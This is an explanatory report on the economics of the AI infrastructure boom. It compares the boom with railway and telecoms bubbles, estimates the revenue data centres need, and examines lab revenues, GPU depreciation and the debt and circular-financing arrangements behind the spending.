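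AI clearly matches two of the four factors and partly matches the other two, which puts it among the technologies at higher risk but doesn't give a probability. The railway evidence raises a doubt about the fourth factor, since Odlyzko says most railway investors were new to shares, but Campbell and Turner found few who were naive. The four factors concern speculation in shares, so they can't be used to predict how many data centres will stand empty or which borrowers will default. Goldfarb warned in an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2019) that investors may see that a technology is useful but underestimate how hard it will be to make money from it.

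### How well AI fits the pattern

AI data centres are busy, and cloud companies have had trouble getting enough computing for their customers. In contrast, most of the telecoms fibre never carried any traffic during the boom. This is good evidence that AI companies are not repeating the telecoms mistake so far, but the railways were busy in 1845 too. Their revenue per mile peaked that year at about £2,500 and fell to about £1,830 by 1848, as new lines opened faster than traffic grew. Heavy use today shows that past building was not excessive, but it is much weaker evidence about the data centres due to open in 2028. The strength of this evidence also depends on the price of computing, because customers may use a lot that they would not buy at full cost.

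The largest buyers of AI equipment also make large profits, unlike Winstar and most of the other telecoms start-ups. They can absorb losses that would have bankrupted a start-up, which makes a chain of defaults less likely. But profitable companies can still waste huge sums. Odlyzko counts two great investment disasters in the telecoms boom, the American fibre networks and the European auctions of 3G mobile phone licences, and estimates that each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros. The winning bidders in Europe were mostly large, established phone companies, and nearly all of them survived, with heavy debts.

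An AI bust looks likely to leave less of lasting value than the railway and fibre busts did, because GPUs lose their value much sooner than track or fibre. The buildings and grid connections would last longer than the chips. Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026) argue in *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* that some bubbles may help long-term growth. For AI, that argument has to rest less on the hardware and more on what people learn from building and using the models. One advantage of short-lived chips is that a glut would clear sooner, because a company that stopped buying them would have far less spare capacity after five years.

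AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, compares the drop with the first stage of the dotcom bust, which was followed by a pause before prices fell further. In the 1840s, spending on railway construction rose for two years after railway shares peaked. AI companies have large purchase commitments too, so a fall in their shares may be a poor guide to how much they will build in 2027.

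### Booms that ended well

The BIS annual report compares AI with four earlier booms, in canals, railways, electricity and dotcom firms, all of which ended in recession. The economic historian David Sicilia told Tech Brew that, based on history, AI is "extremely likely" to be in a bubble. Lists like this can mislead because people remember the booms that crashed and seldom call the others booms. If half of all investment booms end badly, but historians study every crash and only one in five successes, then five-sixths of the cases they study will be crashes.

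Accounts of past booms usually leave out the railway boom of the 1830s. It was about half the size of the 1840s boom, and share prices did collapse. A few years later its lines were earning good money and the crash looked premature. An observer in 1838 who compared it with earlier manias would have called it a bubble and been wrong about whether the railways were worth building. Investors then read too much into this success. In the 1840s they assumed falling prices were temporary, as they had been in the 1830s, and kept paying the instalments due on their shares.

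Forecasters have also underestimated new technologies. Odlyzko recalls that in the early 1980s McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. There were more than 100 million. Krugman predicted in 1998 that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

Goldfarb and Kirsch reduced the problem by including technologies that had no bubble. Alina Sorescu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2018 with 51 major innovations of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and found share-price bubbles around 37 of them, or 73 percent. Their sample is a better starting point for AI than a list of famous crashes, but it is still biased, because an innovation has to succeed to count as major. The 73 percent also covers only share prices. Nobody has a comparable count of how often companies overbuilt, which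 would require a list of large building programmes chosen without regard to how they ended.

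## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Busy data centres show that customers want computing, but those customers may not be paying enough to repay the spending. We can check this by using the costs of the $8.2 billion campus to calculate the price per hour its owner has to charge.

### What the campus must earn

The campus has to earn back its cost plus a yearly return for the people who financed it, known as the cost of capital. Ten percent is a reasonable round figure for a risky project. If equipment costing C earns the same amount every year for n years, the yearly amount that repays it with a return of r is

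C·r / (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)

For the $5.6 billion of equipment, this comes to $1.3 billion a year over six years, $1.5 billion over five or $2.3 billion over three. The building and power works cost $2.6 billion but last much longer, so over 20 years they need only $0.3 billion a year. Running 200 megawatts day and night at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $0.12 billion a year. Staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes might add $0.08 billion. (The electricity price and the $0.08 billion are assumptions.)

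With GPUs filling 70 percent of its capacity, the campus has about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each, or roughly 100,000 GPUs. They can supply 876 million GPU-hours a year, and the prices below are based on that total.

| GPUs earn for | Revenue needed per year | Price per GPU-hour if all hours sell | If 80% sell | If 60% sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $1.8bn | $2.04 | $2.56 | $3.41 |
| Five years | $2.0bn | $2.26 | $2.83 | $3.77 |
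| Three years | $2.8bn | $3.15 | $3.93 | $5.25 |

Idle machines save the owner little, since electricity is only about 7 percent of the yearly cost in the six-year case. An owner whose chips last six years but who sells 60 percent of the hours needs a higher price than one whose chips last three years and sell out. (The campus in the first section could manage on $1.3 billion a year after running costs because it had ten years of earnings and needed only an 8 percent return.)

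Assuming steady earnings is optimistic, because rents for old chips usually fall as better ones arrive. If the equipment's earnings drop by 20 percent each year, it has to earn $2.0 billion in the first year and $0.65 billion in the sixth. More than half of the payback comes in the first two years, so a campus that opens late or fills slowly may never make up the lost earnings.

At these rates, every dollar spent on a campus requires about 22 cents of revenue a year if chips last six years, and 34 cents if they last three. Spending by the wider group of technology companies that analysts track comes to $2.4 trillion for 2025 to 2027, including forecasts. With six-year chips, this spending would require about $520 billion of revenue a year, or $390 billion if a quarter of the spending is unrelated to AI. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $4.05T AI forecast and Forrester’s Predictions 2027*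 (2026) lists estimates of $417 billion a year from Goldman Sachs and $650 billion from J.P. Morgan. The two banks used different tests, so the rough agreement is only weak support for these figures.

### What the labs earn

Revenue at the two largest independent labs is growing very fast. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

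| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9bn | about +$2.5bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

"Adjusted" results leave out some costs, chiefly share-based pay. At OpenAI, this pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Including it raises the loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

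The labs' combined revenue is $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, but their spending on computing matters more to data-centre owners. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion in the quarter, and Anthropic's total operating costs were $17.5 billion. If all of that had gone on computing, it would have come to $154 billion a year, less than the roughly $160 billion a year that the four biggest spenders need to repay their 2026 capital expenditure alone. Those spenders therefore still depend heavily on other customers and on their own products. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, and investors paid the rest. If investors stopped paying before revenue caught up, some of the demand for data centres would disappear.

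Revenue could catch up quickly. Two more doublings would take the two labs to $430 billion a year. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it, and around 250 customers have each spent more than $10 million in twelve months. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

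Some of this revenue is less secure than the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the top five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company estimated 5 to 7 percent came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively and still grew by almost half. This suggests that customers buy much more when prices fall, though the new models OpenAI released at about the same time may explain part of the growth.

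OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, although four quarters at the third quarter's $10 billion would make only $40 billion. If the company multiplied September's revenue by twelve, its revenue was about $4.2 billion in September and averaged $2.9 billion in July and August. The $50 billion figure is a fair guide to future revenue only if September was a typical month.

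### Revenue that appears twice, or not at all

Cloud revenue is also rising fast. Google Cloud took in $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than twice that a year later. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent, and Chittum quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply. But adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would count much of the same money twice.

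Suppose a law firm pays a lab $100, the lab pays a cloud company $60 of that for computing, and the cloud company spends $40 of the $60 on chips. The three sellers report a total of $200 in AI revenue, but the law firm paid only $100. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) tries to remove this kind of double counting from figures for late 2025 and early 2026. Annual AI revenue added up across all sellers was about $386 billion. Removing chip sales left $131 billion, and removing other overlaps, such as OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft, left about $123 billion. Only $63–73 billion of that was based on the most reliable disclosures, such as regulatory filings and dollar figures given on earnings calls.

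Those figures are out of date. Dubach put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $19 billion a year but left the company out of the most reliable group because the number came from its chief executive's comments. Anthropic has since published results in a filing, at a rate of $68 billion a year. Including that revenue would roughly double the reliable total.

Labs also differ in how they record sales made through partners. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those partners kept 20 percent of these sales (an invented figure), Anthropic's revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to about $15.3 billion if it counted only its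 own share, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

Some of AI's benefits never appear as AI revenue. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see and reports the result as advertising revenue, which helped its total revenue rise 26 percent in the third quarter. If AI accounted for five percentage points of that growth, it brought in about $10 billion a year that counts of AI sales would leave out. But AI can also take revenue from older products. Growth in Google's search business slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, and some investors suspect that AI answers are replacing searches. Those seven points are worth about $4 billion a quarter. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of either change AI caused.

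Prices below cost create the opposite problem, because they can inflate demand. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, but that loss includes the cost of developing future models, so OpenAI may not be losing money on each answer. Anthropic's adjusted profit suggests that a lab can cover most of its costs at current prices. A better test would be each lab's revenue from users minus the inference cost of serving them, including free users.

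### Anthropic's net loss

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks running the sale then exercised an option on more shares, and by the time the sale closed investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)), or $93.5 billion worth. In its filings for the sale, Anthropic had reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter.

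Most of that loss was not cash. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $10 billion. If the company's value then quadruples, those shares are worth $40 billion. A company that carries such notes at their current value must record the extra $30 billion as a loss, and the loss grows as the company becomes more valuable. It reflects a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the lender converts, but the company needs no cash to meet it.

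In the first half of 2026, an accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash before spending on buildings and equipment. The pattern was similar in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

The third quarter's operating loss of $567 million is more useful for judging the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and it blamed the change mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. The short-term computing is a real expense, equal to almost 30 percent of revenue.

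Anthropic hopes to move to cheaper long-term computing capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The commitments run over about two decades and equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing.

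### Free cash flow at the hyperscalers

The four biggest spenders report large profits, but their combined free cash flow fell by 70 percent over the year to September 2026. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion a year later, and Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone.

Profit and cash flow differ because of depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. The campus's equipment costs $5.6 billion in cash up front but reduces profit by only $0.93 billion a year for six years. About two-thirds of the four companies' expected 2026 spending is on short-lived equipment. Depreciating that equipment over six years will by itself reduce their profits by about $80 billion a year, so today's profits don't yet include most of the cost.

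Negative free cash flow is better evidence of how much a company relies on lenders and shareholders than of whether its spending is a mistake. A company that opened one $8.2 billion campus every year, each earning its 10 percent return, would have negative free cash flow for the first six years. Alphabet could have brought its free cash flow back to zero by cutting capital expenditure by 18 percent, which a company with no other business could not do so easily. Renting a campus also improves free cash flow at first, because the company pays for it gradually.

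### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It expects no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach those data centres, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

Capital spending in this forecast totals $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Gartner assumes that most AI revenue goes to companies that own few data centres. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) puts data-centre owners' share at no more than 30 percent and reports that total AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. That figure is probably for 2030 alone, since 30 percent of a six-year total of $4.4 trillion would be only $1.3 trillion.

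For the labs, 30 percent looks low as the owners' share of AI revenue. Anthropic spent almost that share of its revenue on short-term computing, not counting anything it bought under long contracts. Ordinary software companies spend a much smaller share on computing, so 30 percent could still be right across the whole market. If total AI revenue matched the forecast, the owners' share would have to be about 71 percent to close the gap.

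A bigger problem with Gartner's test is the cut-off date. The required revenue is larger than all the capital spending, so the test seems to make owners recover nearly everything by the end of 2030, including the cost of data centres that open that year. The campus calculation gives a very different answer for the same spending if each data centre is charged only for the years it has been open. This assumes that spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2030. With a 12 percent return and six-year chips, owners need about $4.3 trillion in revenue through 2030, $0.7 trillion more than Gartner expects them to get. With three-year chips they need $5.4 trillion, $1.8 trillion more than Gartner expects.

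To see what growth would close each gap, suppose owners earned $100 billion from AI in 2025, at the low end of Dubach's range.

| Target for 2025–2030 | Total revenue | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's revenue forecast | $3.6tn | 74% |
| Campus method, six-year chips | $4.3tn | 81% |
| Campus method, three-year chips | $5.4tn | 93% |
| Gartner's requirement | $8.5tn | 115% |

The two labs are growing faster than any of these rates, and Azure is growing more slowly. Such growth would be hard to sustain for five years. At 115 percent a year, owners would take in $4.6 trillion in 2030. At 81 percent, they would need about $1.9 trillion that year.

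Gartner also expects owners to earn a larger share of what they need after 2030. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner's model runs to 2032, by which point owners need a total of more than $14 trillion and get at most $8 trillion. That implies they would earn about $4.4 trillion of the $5.5 trillion they need in 2031 and 2032, or 80 percent, compared with 42 percent through 2030. Gartner does not expect the 12 percent return before the end of 2032. Its forecasts can also change quickly. In October it raised its estimate of worldwide AI spending in 2027 by $413 billion, three months after its previous estimate.

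Gartner separately says that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. A write-down, or impairment, is a loss that a company records when an asset will earn back less than its value in the accounts. The write-downs are smaller than the revenue gap because an owner can miss a 12 percent return and still recover its costs. Neoclouds are the most exposed because they have no advertising or shopping business to support them. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030 (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). It bases this partly on a forecast that spending on rented AI computing will be just $66 billion in 2027. Anthropic's short-term rentals alone already run at $20 billion a year, so either Gartner defines the category narrowly or its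 forecast is too low.

### How long a chip keeps earning

All these calculations depend on how long a GPU remains worth running. The useful life in a company's accounts is an estimate, and a small change in it can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose the campus takes in $1.8 billion a year. If its owner writes off the equipment over six years, it reports a yearly profit of about $0.5 billion before interest and tax. If it uses three years, the cash flows are the same, but it reports a loss of $0.4 billion a year until the equipment is fully written off, and large profits after that.

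In 2020, hyperscalers typically wrote off servers over three or four years, but by 2023 Alphabet and Microsoft were using six. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The same month, Meta extended the estimated life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

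Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, attacked the longer estimates in November 2025, arguing that companies should be shortening useful lives because Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years. He estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its earnings by 27 percent and Meta by 21 percent. Spending has grown a lot since then. If the four biggest spenders wrote off their 2026 equipment purchases over three years instead of six, their yearly costs would rise by about $80 billion.

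Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers write off GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s, which it launched in 2020, were still in heavy use. Burry answered that chips can be in use without being profitable, just as airlines keep old planes for busy periods without earning much from them. He was right that a busy chip can be nearly worthless. But the release of newer chips doesn't necessarily make an old one worthless, because it is still worth running whenever its rent exceeds the cost of powering and housing it. Owners can also move old GPUs from training to inference or other less demanding work.

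CoreWeave offered better evidence, because it concerned prices. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that after a contract ended for a batch of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, a customer took them for a price within 5 percent of the original. That is a good sign for the assumption that chips stay useful for six years, but it is only one batch, and CoreWeave uses the same assumption in its own accounts.

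Market rents moved a lot more. Cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100 during the shortage of 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price on one-year contracts at $1.70 by October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Amazon also raised the price of reserving some GPU servers by about 15 percent in January 2026. Rents for old chips normally fall, so a rise of more than a third in five months suggests that computing had become scarce again. (The campus uses newer chips, which do more work per hour and rent for more, so these prices don't show whether it could charge the $2 to $3 it needs.)

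Scarcity raises the rent on old chips because new chips normally limit what anyone will pay for them. Suppose a new GPU does four times the work of an H100 and rents for $4.80 an hour. If new GPUs are easy to get, no customer will pay more than $1.20 an hour for the H100. If they are sold out, customers may bid the H100's rent up to $2.35. When the shortage ends, the rent drops by about half and the chip loses much more than half its value. With 80 percent of hours sold, costs of $0.60 an hour and three years left to run, the H100 is worth about $28,000 at the higher rent and $8,000 at the lower one.

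Resale prices are therefore likely to swing more than rents. They are also harder to track, because brokers mostly publish asking prices and large owners tend to move old chips to other work instead of selling them. A high asking price in 2026 may reflect the shortage, or the higher cost of memory in new machines, more than the chip's remaining life.

A shortage of electricity delays new data centres, which supports the rent on GPUs already running. But an owner that cannot get more power may replace working chips with more efficient ones. If new equipment costs $40 million a megawatt, it must earn $9.2 million a year per megawatt to recover that cost over six years with a 10 percent return. Replacement is worthwhile once new chips would earn at least $9.2 million a year more per megawatt than the old ones, even if the old ones still make money.

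Anthropic's filing suggests that suppliers expect the shortage to ease and computing to get cheaper within a few years. The company wrote that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If suppliers expected rents to stay this high, they would have little reason to accept less for a long commitment. Part of the difference has other causes, since suppliers will give up some rent for a guaranteed customer, and Anthropic may have signed some of its long contracts before prices rose. Still, anyone who values a six-year-old chip at 2026 rents is probably too optimistic.

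## How the debt contracts share out the risk

If rents for computing fall, who takes the loss depends on the debt contracts. A hyperscaler that borrows in its own name must repay the debt even if the data centre stands empty. But special purpose vehicles and neoclouds now do much of the borrowing, and their lenders rely on a lease, a stock of chips or a promise from another company.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

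Hyperion is a two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana that Meta expects to open in 2029. Meta began building it alone in December 2024. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. A special purpose vehicle called Beignet then sold $27.3 billion of bonds. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* explains the bonds' A+ rating, which is one notch below Meta's own.

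Van Nieuwerburgh puts the whole project at about $30 billion, or $15 million per megawatt, so debt pays for 90 percent of it. On the $8.2 billion campus, buildings and power works alone cost $13 million per megawatt. The bonds therefore probably pay for this project's buildings and power works, and Meta will have to buy the chips separately.

Meta will be the only tenant. It pays rent to Beignet, Beignet pays the bondholders, and the owners keep whatever is left. Meta has signed five successive four-year leases, which run from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. At each renewal it can give up all or part of the campus. Meta also carries the cost of delays and overruns during construction (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Data Centers*).

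The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available to pay a debt divided by the payments due in the same period. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites a ratio of 1.12 for Hyperion from Van Nieuwerburgh's work. If cash falls by a fraction f, Beignet can pay in full only while

1.12 × (1 − f) ≥ 1

so f can be at most 10.7 percent. An 11 percent fall leaves 99.7 cents for every dollar due.

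Suppose Beignet repays the $27.3 billion in equal yearly instalments over 20 years at 6.58 percent, the bonds' yield at issue. (The real schedule may differ.) It then owes roughly $2.5 billion a year and takes in $2.8 billion. If Meta gave up a fifth of the campus and nobody else rented that part, Beignet would be about $260 million a year short.

A ratio of 1.12 would be alarming for a toll road, whose income changes with the traffic. Rent under a lease is steadier. Beignet's income falls only if Meta stops paying or gives up space at a renewal, and for the second case the lenders have a residual value guarantee. This is a tenant's promise to make up the difference if a building it leaves sells for less than an agreed sum. Meta would owe

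max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale price)

On the same assumptions, Beignet would still owe $24.2 billion at the first renewal in 2033. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is also $24.2 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh reports only that the minimums are large enough to repay the bonds). If Meta leaves and the campus sells for $10 billion, Meta pays the other $14.2 billion and the bondholders get all their money back. Without the guarantee they would lose 59 percent of what Beignet owed them.

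With the guarantee, the bondholders' risk depends mostly on Meta, and much less on demand for one campus in Louisiana. For now Meta looks well able to pay, since $14.2 billion is less than a quarter of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But this reliance on Meta also makes bonds on its different projects less separate than they look. A vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion for Meta's part-owned campus in El Paso, Texas. Schmedders notes that S&P gave both Sopaipilla and the Louisiana vehicle a negative outlook when it gave Meta one.

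### What Meta's accounts leave out

American accounting rules let Meta keep most of this off its balance sheet. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a tenant has to count a future renewal only if it is at least 70 percent likely to renew, and the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. If Meta sees an even chance that it will renew in 2033, the renewal doesn't count. The guarantee doesn't count either, because Meta would pay only if it left and the campus also sold for less than the minimum, so it probably won't have to pay. In this example, the first lease would add about $9.5 billion to Meta's liabilities in 2029, when Beignet owes $27.3 billion.

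Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to face one of the two costs, although neither appears in its accounts. This is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum. But such a sale is least likely in a bust, when the liability matters most. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing", because they work much like debt but stay mostly off the company's balance sheet.

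The 6.58 percent yield was about 1.2 percentage points higher than the yield on Meta's own bonds. The difference adds $5.7 billion of interest over the life of the debt, which Beignet passes on to Meta through the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a software company and would value it less if it looked like an owner of infrastructure. Meta was worth $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so the arrangement would offset the extra interest if it raised the share price by about a third of one percent. Meta also gets the right to leave every four years, though the guarantee makes that right expensive to use when computing is cheap.

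### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave borrows to buy the GPUs it rents out. Lenders provide the money in stages, and the customers' payments go towards the loan. If the payments stop, the lenders can take and sell the GPUs.

These loans can be much safer than the company that takes them out. One $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave is non-recourse, meaning that the lenders can claim the chips and the customer contract behind it but not CoreWeave's other property. Moody's rated the loan A3, although it rated CoreWeave itself far below investment grade. If a strong customer is committed until the last payment, the lender needs little confidence in CoreWeave or in the price of used chips. CoreWeave described the loan as the first of its type to be rated investment grade. It followed the loan with smaller ones (CoreWeave, 2026).

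In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan without that protection. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) contrasts the loan with earlier ones, whose contracts ran until the debt matured.

Suppose CoreWeave repays the $2.6 billion in five equal annual instalments at 9 percent interest. It pays $0.67 billion a year, and after three years it still owes $1.2 billion, or 45 percent of the loan. Suppose also that the chips earn $0.9 billion a year after running costs until the original contracts end after three years. CoreWeave then has to find new customers for three-year-old chips. If the chips earn half as much as before, CoreWeave falls short of its loan payments by more than $0.2 billion a year, and the resale value of the lenders' collateral has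 probably fallen too.

Individual contracts vary around the average, and a few may last the full five years while others may end after one. CoreWeave presents the gap as evidence that lenders are confident about long-term demand, and says shorter contracts bring in more kinds of customers at higher margins. The lenders still charged for the risk. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) gives the interest rate as 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing. CoreWeave borrowed the same amount in 2025 at 4 points above SOFR. The difference costs $39 million a year once CoreWeave has drawn the whole loan.

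CoreWeave has the same problem with its buildings. It signs data-centre leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Some investors compare it to WeWork, which did this with offices and went bankrupt. CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft is very likely to honour its contracts, but it also has its own data centres, and if it needed less computing it would have good reason to stop using the rented ones first. CoreWeave has been finding other large customers, such as Meta, which agreed in March 2026 to pay it about $21 billion for capacity through 2032.

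CoreWeave can't easily afford a gap between customers. Its revenue more than doubled to $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it had $104 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But net interest cost it $640 million, a quarter of revenue, and it lost $626 million.

### Guarantees from chipmakers

Nvidia has promised that until April 2032 it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Nvidia says the agreement ensures that computing is available when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The agreement also helps CoreWeave borrow, because lenders know that Nvidia will pay for at least some of the idle machines.

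Nvidia's promise is small next to CoreWeave's business. If Nvidia has to pay at most $6.3 billion, that is about $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave's revenue is running at $10 billion a year. The promise could cover the loss of a medium-sized customer but not of Microsoft.

Nvidia would also have to pay at a bad time, since CoreWeave will have the most unsold capacity when demand for GPUs is weak. Nvidia is profitable enough that $1 billion a year would do it little harm. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* describes a larger deal in which the same problem is more serious. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt, Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover the shortfall.

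If that happens when the vehicle still owes $25 billion and the chips sell for $8 billion, Broadcom would owe the remaining $17 billion. It would owe this just after one of its big customers had failed, and while many used chips were for sale. The holders of the senior notes, who are paid first, depend on Broadcom's promise, while the holders of the junior notes depend on the value of the chips.

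### Circular financing

Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and sells it chips. According to Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*, Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The table shows where that money would go if CoreWeave spent all of it on Nvidia GPUs that cost Nvidia $0.5 billion to make.

| Step | Nvidia's accounts | CoreWeave's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new CoreWeave shares | Cash −$2bn; investments +$2bn | Cash +$2bn; shareholders' equity +$2bn |
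| CoreWeave buys GPUs | Revenue +$2bn; costs +$0.5bn; cash +$1.5bn | Cash −$2bn; equipment +$2bn |
| Position afterwards | Profit of $1.5bn; $0.5bn less cash; $2bn of shares | $2bn of chips; no revenue yet |

Nvidia has in effect swapped chips for shares. It reports $2 billion of revenue, although none of the money came from outside the two companies.

Whether the demand was real depends on how much the chips earn. To repay $2 billion over six years with a 10 percent return, they have to earn $0.46 billion a year after running costs. If drug companies and banks pay that much to use them, Nvidia has financed a sound purchase that CoreWeave could not yet afford. CoreWeave's shares should then hold their value, and Nvidia may do better than if it had sold the chips for cash.

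If nobody rents the chips, CoreWeave writes off $2 billion of equipment. If Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave also become worthless, Nvidia's loss over the whole deal is only the $0.5 billion it spent making the chips. But it reported $2 billion of revenue in one year and, on a different line of its accounts, a $2 billion investment loss in a later year. Investors who valued Nvidia by its sales growth in the first year paid too much.

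Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity can extend the loop. If Nvidia pays $0.5 billion for that capacity, CoreWeave reports the payment as revenue. The payment also reflects real demand if Nvidia needed the computing for its own research, which it may, since it also rents from Amazon. If Nvidia leaves the machines idle, the payment only makes demand for CoreWeave's computing look higher than it is.

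Money is also hard to trace. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, so it may have been able to borrow another $2 billion and buy the same chips without Nvidia's investment. In that case, the investment reduced how much CoreWeave had to borrow but created no extra chip sales.

Outside lenders can make the effect much larger. If they put up four dollars for every dollar of equity, Nvidia's $2 billion supports $8 billion of loans, and CoreWeave can buy $10 billion of chips. Most of the money Nvidia receives for those chips then comes from lenders, who will be repaid only if CoreWeave finds enough customers. Telecom equipment makers took this risk themselves by lending to their customers. Nvidia is now trying to bring in outside lenders, and in August it announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

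Some of the financing loops pass through an AI lab. In September 2026 the Japanese company SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of bonds rated below investment grade, mainly to make the last $10 billion payment on a $30 billion investment in OpenAI (*An Eleven Billion Bond Does Not Diversify AI Risk*, 2026). OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue, and much of that spending goes on computing from companies such as Oracle, which buy chips from Nvidia. Part of the cloud companies' revenue therefore comes from SoftBank's bondholders.

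### How much debt there is

Chicago Booth published estimates of how much the AI companies and their landlords owe.

| Type of debt | Amount | What the lenders mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520bn | The whole company's profits |
| Data-centre and project loans | $250bn | Rent from the tenants |
| Private credit | $200bn | Varies by deal |
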